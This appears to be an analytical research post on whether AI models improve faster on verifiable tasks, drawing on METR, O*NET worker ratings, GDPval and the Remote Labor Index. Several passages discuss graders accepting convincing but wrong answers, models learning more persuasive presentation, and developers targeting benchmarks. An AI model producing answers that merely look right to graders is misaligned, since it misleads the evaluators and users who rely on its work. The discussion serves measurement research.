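The doubling time can be short because models are improving quickly or because longer tasks are only slightly harder for them than short ones. In the July data, the slope for the best models is −0.308, so a model with a 60% success rate on one task would have a rate of about 52% on a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the slope in data from METR, whose tasks are mostly software and research problems, and got −1.08. With that slope, the same tenfold increase in length would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

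| | Slope | Yearly gain in log-odds | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version | −0.387 | 0.369 | 3.8 months |
| July version | −0.308 | 0.411 | 2.7 months |
| July's gain with METR's slope | −1.08 | 0.411 | 9.5 months |

The last two rows have the same gain, but one looks three and a half times as fast as the other. The first two rows show the same problem within one study. The estimated gain rose by 11% between March and July, but the doubling time fell by more than a quarter because the slope also became flatter.

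Slopes also differ a great deal between job families, and this makes doubling times useless for comparing them. Suppose every family gained exactly 0.369 a year, the overall figure in the March version. The slopes that Mertens and colleagues estimated for each family would then give these doubling times:

| Job family | Slope | Doubling time with the same yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | −0.93 | 9 months |
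| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | −0.41 | 4 months |
| Computing and mathematics | −0.25 | 2.4 months |
| Legal | −0.04 | 12 days |
| Food preparation and serving | −0.01 | 3 days |

The legal and food slopes are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so their doubling times are just noise. Someone who compared doubling times anyway would conclude that AI was improving six times faster at law than at programming. In construction, models did slightly better on longer tasks, so newer models wouldn't have a doubling time.

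Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to report changes in the success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compares nine benchmarks, treats a time horizon as meaningful only if doubling the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by at least 0.25 for at least half the models. Video questions failed this test because models do nearly as well on long videos as on short ones. The July slope of −0.308 per tenfold increase in task length is a drop of only about 0.09 per doubling. This slope describes the best models as a group rather than individually, but the drop is so far below 0.25 that the doubling time of 2.7 months shouldn't carry much weight.

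### When the ranking reverses

The choice of unit can change which kind of work appears to be improving faster. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for its full series, and the cross-domain comparison puts it at about four months since 2024. The broad sample of work looks faster than either, with a doubling time of 2.7 months.

Converting METR's figures into log-odds gives the opposite answer. On METR's tasks, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6 on average. If models double their time horizon every 196 days, their log-odds therefore rise by about $0.6 \times 365/196 \approx 1.1$ a year. If they double it every four months, the rise is 1.8 a year. Both are larger than the gain of 0.411 on the broad sample.

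The size of this lead is uncertain. The slope of −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data is only 0.33 per doubling, a little over half of METR's own average. This is probably because METR fits a separate curve to each model, and a single curve fitted to weak and strong models together is flatter. With the flatter slope, the gain on METR's tasks is about 0.6 a year over the full series and 1.0 a year since 2024, which is still more than on the broad sample.

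The verifiability thesis predicts a faster gain on METR's tasks, since programs can score most of them. But the two studies also test different abilities. METR's models work as agents that can run code and correct their mistakes, while the models in the broad sample write one short answer. Training effort and data also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in gains is due to checkability.

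METR's comparison of benchmarks also doesn't settle whether AI improves fastest on checkable tasks. In science questions, mathematics and coding, the length of task that models can complete doubles every two to six months. Models can handle only much shorter tasks when they have to operate a computer screen, but that length is growing at a similar rate. For Tesla's self-driving system, the only case not based on a benchmark, doubling takes about 20 months. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR had to assume the 0.6 slope. When it tested this assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems whose true slope is much steeper, it overestimated the rate of progress. The selection problem also applies here, since METR warns that benchmarks may favour domains where progress is about to happen.

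### Which unit to use

Percentage points are easy to understand, and they are the right unit for an employer who wants to know how much more work AI can take over. But they are misleading for comparing speeds of progress near 0% and 100%, because of the S-shaped curve described earlier. Here, a gain of 0.411 in log-odds raises a success rate of 60% to 69%, but raises a rate of 95% to only 96.6%.

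Within the broad sample, the choice between percentage points and log-odds hardly matters, because most success rates lie between 40% and 70%, where the two measures give nearly the same result. The same yearly gain in log-odds would raise legal work by 10.1 points from 49.8% and computing by 9.8 points from 55.6%. The choice matters much more in a comparison with METR's tasks, which range from those models almost always complete to those they almost never do.

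The best unit for comparing domains is the yearly gain in log-odds on tasks of a fixed length. It avoids the compression of scores near 0% and 100%, and it doesn't make progress look faster in domains where long tasks are no harder than short ones. However, unreliable marking makes the gain look smaller, which matters for the verifiability thesis.

The model that Mertens and colleagues use to justify their equation shows why. They suppose that a task requires a certain number of dependent steps, which grows with its length as $T^\gamma$. A model can get through some number of steps before its first fatal mistake, and the logarithm of that number rises by $\rho$ a year. Random variation around this has a spread of $\sigma$. The model succeeds if it gets through all the steps, which leads to

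$$\delta = \frac{\rho}{\sigma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

If $\sigma$ doubles, both the gain and the slope halve, even though the models are improving just as fast. The doubling time stays the same, because $\sigma$ cancels and leaves $\log_{10}2 \times \gamma/\rho$. This is one advantage of the doubling time, but it can compare progress in two domains fairly only if $\gamma$ is the same in both.

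Like $\sigma$, workers' marking errors shrink the measured gain, though the two are not quite the same. Suppose the true success rate rises from 50% to 70%, and workers misjudge one answer in five, whether the answer is right or wrong. The observed rate would rise from 50% to 62%, and the gain in log-odds would fall from 0.85 to 0.49. If workers make more errors on hard-to-check tasks, those tasks will appear to improve more slowly even when AI is improving equally fast on both kinds.

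Several workers marking the same answers would show how large this error is, but in the MIT study only one worker marks the five answers to a scenario. None of the five is written by a human, so the study also has no baseline like the 68% acceptance rate that METR used to work out how strict its maintainers were.

### How much similar gains can tell us

The similar gains across job families are still informative. If the best models had been improving quickly at computing tasks and barely at management, this study would probably have shown it. A rough calculation from the March version's standard error, adjusted for 60,000 ratings with the same mix of jobs, suggests that the July data are enough to detect a difference of about 0.17 a year between those two families. That is well under half of the overall gain.

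Estimates for small families are less precise. Legal work accounted for 250 of the 17,205 ratings in March. At the same share of 60,000 ratings, it would have about 870, of which about 450 would be for the best models. The margin of error on the legal gain would be around 0.33 a year either way. Legal work could be improving at a quarter of the average rate, or nearly twice the average rate, and still look broadly similar to the average.

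Job family is also a poor stand-in for verifiability. The restaurant bills belong to food preparation and serving, but their totals are either right or wrong. In one of the study's computing scenarios, a network administrator needs a plan for a training session to help 25 colleagues move to a new login system. Nobody can be sure from the plan whether the colleagues will learn anything. The RL Feasibility Index rates computing as the family best suited to reinforcement learning, but an average over a family doesn't show which of these two tasks is easier to check.

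Mixing tasks like this dilutes any effect. Suppose checkable tasks gain 0.6 a year and hard-to-check ones 0.3. If 60% of computing tasks and 40% of management tasks are checkable, computing gains 0.48 and management 0.42. The difference of 0.06 is a fifth of the real effect and, by the calculation above, too small to detect in the July data. Families could therefore show similar gains even if AI were improving twice as fast on checkable tasks.

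### Checkability gets back in

Mertens and colleagues didn't need an answer key, so their sample is far more varied than a typical benchmark. But several of their filters may have removed hard-to-check work.

The first is GPT-4's screening. GPT-4 was instructed to put tasks involving "tacit knowledge or expertise that cannot be easily articulated in text" in the lowest category, which the study leaves out. An experienced teacher, for example, may know that a class has stopped following without being able to explain how. Someone who can't explain a skill will probably also struggle to write down what counts as doing it well, so this rule is likely to exclude hard-to-check work more often than checkable work.

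The second filter was applied after the marking. The survey asked workers whether they had enough information and context to judge the answers accurately, and the study dropped the data of anyone who didn't agree. This is sensible if the aim is reliable scores, but it is a problem for testing the thesis, because a task is hard to check when people can't judge the answers. The quality checks also removed workers whose scores hardly varied. Many of them were probably clicking through the survey, but an honest worker who couldn't tell five strategy memos apart would also give them similar scores.

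The scenarios are also tidier than the work they represent, because each one has to contain everything the model needs. In a real office, someone may spend most of the week finding out which figures are current and who has to approve the plan. Barres and colleagues describe an employee sorting out start dates after a merger. In these scenarios, that employee would get a 150-word summary of the handbook, the agreement and everyone's recollections. Models could therefore improve faster or slower on the scenarios than on the job itself.

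The 700-word limit has a similar effect on long tasks. One scenario, which takes a person about a week, asks for a nine-month programme to train future managers, with selection criteria, a curriculum, job rotations and a budget of $150,000. Writing a good 700-word plan for this is an achievement, but it leaves out most of the work that makes the job take a week. This may partly explain why success falls so little as tasks get longer. The limit may also hide progress, since a newer model that could write the full 40-page programme can't do so in 700 words.

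### Answers that look right

Workers may also accept an answer that sounds good but is wrong, and this seems most likely when the answer is hard to check. A worker can check a bill by adding it up, but a flaw in a training programme for new managers may not show until they start work.

What this does to the measured gain depends on whether workers' leniency changes. Let $p$ be the true success rate and $L$ the share of bad answers that workers accept. The observed success rate is

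$$p + L(1-p)$$

If $L$, the share of inadequate outputs that workers accept, stays at 30% while the true success rate rises from 40% to 60%, the observed rate rises from 58% to 72%. Models look better than they are at both dates, but the measured gain is 14 points instead of 20. Constant leniency on hard-to-check tasks would therefore exaggerate how much faster AI improves on checkable ones.

If newer models write more convincingly, the error goes the other way. Suppose the true rate stays at 40% and the share of bad answers that workers accept rises from 20% to 40%. The observed rate then climbs from 52% to 64%, about as much as the whole gain in the study, although the work has not improved. Such false gains on hard-to-check tasks could hide faster real progress on checkable ones. Nobody has measured how $L$ changed over these models, so the direction of the error is unknown.

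One of the study's examples shows how presentation can affect a mark. The task is to write a weekend staff rota for a hotel using no more than 760 working hours. The worker found one model's answer confusing and said it missed steps. Mertens and colleagues add that it states the rota is within the limit without showing the hours. The listed shifts add up to 402 hours, so the statement was true. The better-rated answer lists every shift in a table and gives a total of 514, which is also correct. The worker had other reasons to prefer the second rota, and a manager would too. But one of its advantages was that it was easier to check, and a model that learns to produce answers that are easy to check will get higher marks even if its rotas are no better.

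Progress also appears under stricter marking. In the March version, for a task of median length, models from 2025 beat older ones by about 0.32 in log-odds at the "minimally sufficient" standard, 0.37 at "average" and 0.39 at "superior". If newer models had only become better at producing barely acceptable work, their advantage should have shrunk as the standard rose. But a convincing wrong answer can also get a 9, so this pattern doesn't rule out a change in leniency.

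The models in the study came out between June 2023 and August 2025, and the trend for the best ones covers only about fifteen months. If developers have put a growing share of their effort into training with automatic graders since then, AI may have improved faster on checkable tasks than on others in 2026, and these ratings would not show it.

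## Progress on messier and expert-graded tasks

AI systems do worse on messy work than on tidy work, but that alone doesn't show that they are improving at it more slowly. The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, gives an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes a doubling every 218 days. At that pace, AI reaches a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1. That date slips by 0.6 years if horizons on real work are only half as long, but by 4.8 years if they take twice as long to double.

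### METR's messiness scores

The time horizon paper uses 170 tasks in software and AI research. METR checked the roughly 100 that take people a minute or more for 16 complications, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or the risk of an irreversible mistake. A task's messiness score is the number of complications it has. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

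Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But performance seemed to improve at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

In log-odds, the messier tasks may even have improved faster, because they started from a lower level. A rise from 5% to 45%, for example, is a gain of 2.7, compared with 1.7 for a rise from 30% to 70%.

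However, the comparison could easily miss a moderate lag on messy work, because each half has at most about 50 tasks, and fewer without the long ones. If the gains on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 45 points, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 18 points either way.

Messiness is also only a rough proxy for verifiability, because a task can be fairly messy and still have an exact answer key. Only about four of the 16 complications concern checking: the scoring is partly manual, the agent has no ready way to check its answer, the scoring criteria are partly hidden, or a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless. Kwa and colleagues say that all their tasks are scored automatically, so the first complication can hardly have varied.

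They noticed that models struggled when they couldn't check their own work. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the model to guess a hidden function when testing each guess carried a penalty. But this observation is also about the level of performance, not how fast it improves.

METR acknowledges that it chose the complications partly because current models seemed to have trouble with them. This probably made the newest models look worse on messy tasks, and so made progress there look slower. It is mildly reassuring that models still improved equally on both halves of the tasks.

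Making a task messier for people doesn't always make it harder for models. METR made a messier version of a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, giving the files and folders meaningless names and making the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", so o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing (the file was called "ARA report") and guessed. With the vaguer question, it searched more widely.

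### The dispute over METR's tasks

Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's headline result. The chart he refers to presumably includes tasks longer than an hour, since a success rate that has risen by 40 points must be at least 40%. His point is fair about how much real work the models could do, but it doesn't show how fast they were improving.

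Another of his criticisms does concern the rate. METR paid its human testers by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and they often lacked experience with the code. METR's engineers fixed issues in their own projects 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. If experts' speed advantage is larger on long tasks than on short ones, the true time horizon has grown more slowly than METR's graph suggests. This problem has little effect on the messiness comparison, which uses success rates and relies on human times only to sort the tasks by length.

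There are also few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 that take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025. An even split by messiness would leave seven in each half, far too few to compare rates.

The most basic objection is that METR couldn't have found slower progress on truly messy work because it didn't test any. METR's researchers have replied to such criticism by pointing to the paper's other checks on whether the trend holds elsewhere:

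| Check | Finding | Level or rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the shortest tasks and use only models since 2023 | Horizons double every 172 days, against 207 for the full series, which is within the margin of error | Rate |
| Repeat the analysis on SWE-bench Verified | Horizons double about every 70 days | Rate |
| Try models on unpublished issues from METR's own code | Models do worse than METR's engineers' times predict, but about as well as contractors' times predict | Level |
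| Split the tasks by messiness | Lower success on messier tasks, similar gains | Both |

The first two checks measure rates of progress, but only on tasks that a program can score. The 70-day figure is also doubtful, because four of the tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes took METR's testers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. People graded the work on issues from METR's own code, but the paper reports no trend over time for those issues. The critics are right that the paper doesn't measure progress on very messy work, but they haven't shown that such progress is slower.

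The penalty of 8 percentage points per messiness point can't be extended to much messier work. A research paper would score 6 to 12 messiness points above the average task, which implies a success rate 47 to 96 percentage points lower. Kwa and colleagues offer the penalty only as a rough linear summary, and it clearly stops holding well before that level of messiness.

### Similar trends from very different levels

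In METR's comparison of nine benchmarks, described in the previous section, models' time horizons as of March 2025 were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser than for software and reasoning. Since the growth rates are similar, METR describes this gap as a lag of about two years. A factor of 50, for example, is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

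Poor checkability probably doesn't explain that lag, because the computer-use benchmarks are also scored by programs. Clumsy tools may explain some of it. The paper on OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

METR suspects that ease of scoring affects progress, noting that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It doesn't know whether performance on real tasks lags by a constant factor or is improving at a different rate. Its data mostly lacks the core skills of management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the US. In a version from September 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still reports similar exponential trends across domains, though the horizons themselves probably differ by several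 orders of magnitude.

### GDPval and professional judgement

Benchmarks with human graders offer a more direct comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built from work in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and the result a person had produced. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the models' results with the human ones without being told which was which.

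These tasks are fairly hard to check. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes on average, about 27% of the 404 minutes needed to do the task. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. If those disagreements came from random errors spread evenly over all comparisons, each expert would be wrong about 18% of the time, and a model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so experts probably agree on clearly bad work and disagree more when the two results are close in quality.

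OpenAI's models improved quickly on this test. The win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a gain of about 1.2 a year in log-odds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led at the time, doing at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported a later score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and Arora (2025) discusses this score in the blog post *GDPVAL*. If the two scores treat ties in the same way, the log-odds rose by 1.3 in four months, or about 4 a year. OpenAI published GDPval between the two model releases. A single increase can't show that the benchmark attracted the effort, but a company that publishes a test of professional work has an obvious reason to do well on it.

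Some gains were easy to make. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to check its formatting, which removed the squares and raised the model's win rate by five points. A program can detect these squares, so human experts' scores on a hard-to-check task can rise because models get better at its checkable parts.

GDPval is also tidier than ordinary office work. It leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication with other people, and graders considered 89% of the requests well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Since they tested only one model this way, this result also shows a level of performance rather than how quickly models are improving.

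Later scores on a version called GDPval-AA don't continue the expert-graded series. Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted OpenAI's tasks and reports Elo ratings, which come from comparing models with each other. The original version launched with a language model as the judge. On version 2, GPT-6 Astra's rating is about 45 points below that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on each.

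### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a much harder test. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Most are past jobs that freelancers sold to the researchers, including the brief, the files and the finished work. Half of the projects had taken more than 11.5 hours. A project counts as automated if human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

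The researchers first tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they asked evaluators to judge each result as a whole. Ease of checking still affected which projects they used. They excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that is awkward to judge on their web platform, such as back-end programming. Back-end programming is an odd exclusion here, because automatic tests can check much of it.

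Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is by itself weak evidence that they reliably recognise acceptable work, because nearly every project failed at first. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The best system completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later human-graded scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder both report a top score of 16.1%, which differs from 15.8% by less than one project. Import AI dates the 16.1% score to July 2026.

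The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is 2.0 in log-odds over eight or nine months, or nearly 3 a year. The margin of error on the 2.0 is about ±0.9, mainly because the starting score reflects only six successful projects. The test setup also changed. The newer models could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised their work before they submitted it. Fable 5 had a default budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. Some of the gain comes from these changes, but it's impossible to tell how much from the published scores.

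The center also tested whether a language model could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge until its scores for four earlier models matched the human ones, then used it on two new models:

| Models | Human evaluators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

From the earlier models to Opus 4.8, the human score rose by 5 points and the judge's score by nearly 16. The judge had been accurate for the earlier models, so almost all of its later error became error in the measured rate of progress. Its rank correlation with the human results was still 0.90, so a judge can rank models well enough for a leaderboard while badly mismeasuring how fast they improve.

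In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. An AI judge could notice this only by opening the model in the right software and inspecting it, which AI agents still find difficult. If researchers used such judges for hard-to-check work, they would overstate progress on it and so understate any lead that checkable tasks have. The Center for AI Safety still uses human judges.

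### Answers and proofs in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can hold the subject fixed and vary how hard the work is to check. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, but someone has to read a written proof line by line, because one false step can invalidate it.

In early 2025, the best models already matched top human competitors on math contests that ask only for a number, but they did far worse on proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had people mark models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the marks, and every other model got less than 5%.

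Four months later, unreleased systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Most of the gap had closed at this level of difficulty.

Both the contest and the type of system changed between the under-5% and 83% results, so the difference doesn't measure four months of progress. MathArena, the project behind the earlier test, also graded publicly available models on the international contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 points out of 42, or 31%, not far above its earlier result. Much of the apparent jump therefore came from comparing released models with experimental ones.

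Both of the 2025 systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so proof-checking software wasn't verifying their answers during the contest. If it had been, it would be a possible explanation for the progress, because it makes hard-to-check proofs checkable. In Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a program can verify each step of a proof. Google DeepMind used Lean in 2024, when its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry systems together scored 28 out of 42.

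Formal proofs may still have helped in training, and neither company published enough detail to rule this out. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced its result (not the Wei of Wei's law), said that progress on informal proofs required going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. If he is right, the result is evidence against a strict version of the verifiability thesis, but that evidence rests on OpenAI's description of its own unpublished method.

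Final-answer tests have less and less room to show gains. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Proof scores could now catch up simply because final-answer scores can't go much higher, so a narrowing gap would no longer show that models were improving faster at proofs.

### Comparing the rates

The series with human graders have risen at least as fast as METR's, which relies on programs:

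| Series | Grader | Period | Yearly gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon tasks | Programs | Since 2024 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| GDPval, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Professionals | May 2024 to August 2025 | 1.2 |
| GDPval, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Professionals | August to December 2025 | about 4 |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained evaluators and experts | October 2025 to July 2026 | nearly 3 |

The figures provide no evidence that progress slows when a person does the grading. They are also too weak to show that AI now improves faster on hard-to-check work, because the two highest figures cover short, recent periods, when progress may have been faster everywhere, and the Remote Labor Index's set-up changed partway through.

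The human-graded tasks are also easier to check than much of the work they represent. Each has a clear brief, and graders can compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which clients don't normally have. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs.

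Developers may also have worked specifically to raise their scores on both benchmarks. Anyone can train or test a model on GDPval's 220 public tasks. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for its gains, but a developer can still buy similar freelance projects and train a model on those.

All of these series belong in the causal model's column for tasks with a benchmark. They suggest that hard-to-check tasks can improve quickly when developers pay attention to them, which makes a very large direct effect of verifiability less likely. The worker-rated O*NET sample is closer to the column without benchmarks, because those tasks had no leaderboard. Its gain was only about 0.4 a year, as would be expected if attention drives progress. However, the O*NET study also limited models to a single short answer, while the agents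 in the Remote Labor Index could use professional software for a whole day.

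## Studies that would test the claim

Checkable tasks may look faster only because of which tasks and scores enter the record, which would make the gap a measurement artefact. They may also improve faster because benchmarks draw developers' attention to them, or because a good grader speeds up improvement by itself. These explanations make different predictions once experts grade the work:

| Study | Measurement artefact | Attention drawn by benchmarks | Direct effect of verifiability |
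|---|---|---|---|
| Experts grade a broad panel of tasks | Both kinds of task gain equally | Checkable tasks gain more, because more of them have benchmarks | Checkable tasks gain more, with or without benchmarks |
| A developer gets a private training grader | Expert grades rise no faster than before | No faster than before | Faster |
| Someone publishes a benchmark | Reported scores rise, but expert grades rise no faster | Expert grades rise faster | Faster only if the benchmark brings a grader that developers can train with |
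| The same model trains with a better or worse reward | Expert grades hardly differ | Hardly differ, since effort is equal | Better rewards give higher expert grades |
| Researchers publish half of a set of new tests | No difference by kind or by publication | Published tasks gain more | Checkable tasks gain more even when withheld |

All three explanations could be partly true, so a study has to estimate the size of each effect. A confound such as plentiful data could also produce the panel result that a direct effect predicts, so no single study would be enough.

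### A panel of work tasks

Researchers could draw a broad sample of tasks from O\*NET, score how verifiable each one is before collecting any results, and have each new generation of models attempt them over several years. They would save all the work and grade it at the end. For example, a solicitor could grade lease reviews from 2026, 2027 and 2028 in shuffled order, without labels and with some human reviews mixed in. If solicitors had become stricter over those years, that wouldn't skew the comparison, because they would be equally strict with the old work.

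Changing the tasks or the marking scheme partway through a study would be hard to correct for. Costa estimates that roughly 23 to 31 systems would have to be tested on both versions of a benchmark to detect a 10% difference in how fast scores grow on the two versions.

The analysis would fit this equation:

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = a_i + \delta R_m + \theta\,(V_i \times R_m) + \sum_k \kappa_k\,(X_{ik} \times R_m)$$

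Here $p_{im}$ is the chance that an expert accepts model $m$'s work on task $i$, $a_i$ is the task's starting level, and $R_m$ is the model's release date in years. $V_i$ is the task's verifiability, measured in standard deviations from the average. The $X_{ik}$ are other properties of the task, such as its length, its difficulty for people, how digital it is and how much public data exists for it.

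The key parameter is $\theta$, the interaction of verifiability with time. If $\delta$ is 0.4 and $\theta$ is 0.1, an average task gains 0.4 a year in log-odds, a task one standard deviation more checkable gains 0.5, and a task one standard deviation less checkable gains 0.3.

The starting levels $a_i$ absorb anything that makes a task permanently easier or harder for AI. A confound can bias $\theta$ only by affecting how fast models improve, so the equation multiplies each control by the release date as well. (With only a few ratings per task, it is safer to estimate the spread of the starting levels than each level separately, and then $V_i$ and the controls also need terms of their own.)

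A clearly positive $\theta$ would indicate that checkable tasks improve faster even after allowing for the measured controls, but uneven marking errors could produce the same result. In the earlier example, misjudging one answer in five shrank a gain of 0.85 in log-odds to 0.49. If experts misjudged only one in twenty on checkable tasks, the same gain would be measured as 0.75 on those tasks, and the difference would look like good evidence for the thesis.

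To correct for this, several experts should mark the same random share of the answers. Costa describes statistical models that need such overlapping marks and can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work, but they can't detect a mistake that all the experts share.

### Why not control for having a benchmark?

Adding a control for whether a task has a benchmark, so that $\theta$ shows only the direct effect, removes any effect that runs through benchmarks. It can also create a false effect if commercial value drives both the benchmark and the gain.

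Suppose there are 500 checkable and 500 hard-to-check tasks, and half of each group is commercially valuable. Valuable tasks gain 20 points and the others gain 10, regardless of how easy they are to check. Checkable tasks are easy to benchmark, so researchers build benchmarks for 80% of them, whether or not they are valuable. They build benchmarks for only 40% of the valuable hard-to-check tasks and none of the other hard-to-check tasks.

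| | Checkable tasks | Hard-to-check tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With a benchmark | 200 valuable, 200 others: average gain 15 | 100 valuable: average gain 20 |
| Without a benchmark | 50 valuable, 50 others: average gain 15 | 150 valuable, 250 others: average gain 13.75 |
| All tasks | 15 | 15 |

The plain comparison in the last row is correct, because checkability has no effect here. But among tasks with benchmarks, the hard-to-check ones seem to gain 5 points more, because they got a benchmark only if they were valuable. An ordinary regression that controls for having a benchmark would estimate that checkable tasks improve 1.9 points more slowly.

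Commercial value is a sensible control as long as researchers measure it before the period starts, for instance from what employers spent on the work. In this example, controlling for value would give the correct estimate of zero. Researchers should leave the existence of a benchmark out of the main regression, and they can use other designs to estimate the effect of attention.

### Joining two existing data sets

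Part of the panel may already exist. The worker ratings from Mertens and colleagues cover 6,648 tasks from version 29.2 of O\*NET, and the RL Feasibility Index gives verification scores for most non-physical tasks in version 30.0. Researchers could match the two datasets by occupation and task number, then estimate $\theta$ with the verification score as $V_i$.

The difference in versions shouldn't be much of an obstacle to a join. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched their index to labels from the older version 27.2 and kept 10,011 of the 10,045 non-physical tasks with valid scores. They have also published their scores for each task. The join would need the worker ratings for each task too.

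Nobody seems to have published this join. Gan comes closest by scoring the same O\*NET statements for execution and for AI capability, but those scores cover what AI can do at one date, not how fast it has improved.

Joining the index's scores to data on AI gains would quickly test Karpathy's claim that verifiability is the most predictive feature. If he is right, the verification score should predict gains better than any of the index's seven other scores.

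A positive result would be hard to interpret because the language model that scored the tasks probably had information about where AI had improved, and its instructions included much of the thesis. Both would tend to bias the scores toward the thesis. A precise estimate near zero would therefore be more informative. However, the worker survey's filters probably removed some of the tasks that are hardest to check, which would make any effect harder to detect.

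### How many ratings the panel needs

The worker ratings also give a rough idea of the sample size needed. Mertens and colleagues used 31,596 ratings to estimate how models' gains vary with task length, with a standard error of 0.031 for each tenfold increase in length. The middle 80% of tasks take between half an hour and 25 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.66 in the base-10 logarithm of task length if those logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard error for a difference of one standard deviation is therefore $0.031 \times 0.66 \approx 0.0205$. With the same number of ratings, the standard error for verifiability should be similar if the verifiability score isn't correlated with the controls.

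For an 80% chance of detecting a $\theta$ of 0.1, the standard error must be about $0.1/2.8 = 0.0357$. The number of ratings needed is

$$31{,}596 \times \left(\frac{0.0205}{0.0357}\right)^2 \approx 10{,}400$$

That is optimistic, because verifiability overlaps with other properties. If the controls explain 80% of the variation in true verifiability, the number of ratings needed rises fivefold to 52,000. Noise in the verifiability scores raises it further, because the controls remove most of the real variation but none of the noise. If noise also makes up a fifth of the variation in the scores, the panel needs about 117,000 ratings.

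Waiting is cheaper than buying more ratings. The trend in the worker data covers about 15 months. Over three years, the release dates would be spread 2.4 times as widely, which divides the number of ratings needed by $2.4^2$, or 5.76. The panel would then need about 20,000 ratings, for example from 2,000 tasks with two scenarios each and five models' answers to each scenario.

Researchers could also reduce the number of ratings needed by choosing tasks that weaken the usual link between checkability and the other properties. If the controls then explained only half of the variation, about 5,400 ratings would be enough.

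The tasks also have to stay difficult. At a gain of 0.411 log-odds a year, a success rate of 70% would reach about 89% after three years, and a rating at that level carries less than half as much information as one at 70%. But harder tasks take longer to mark. 20,000 ratings take 5,000 hours at 15 minutes per answer, and about 36,000 hours at the 109 minutes that GDPval's experts needed.

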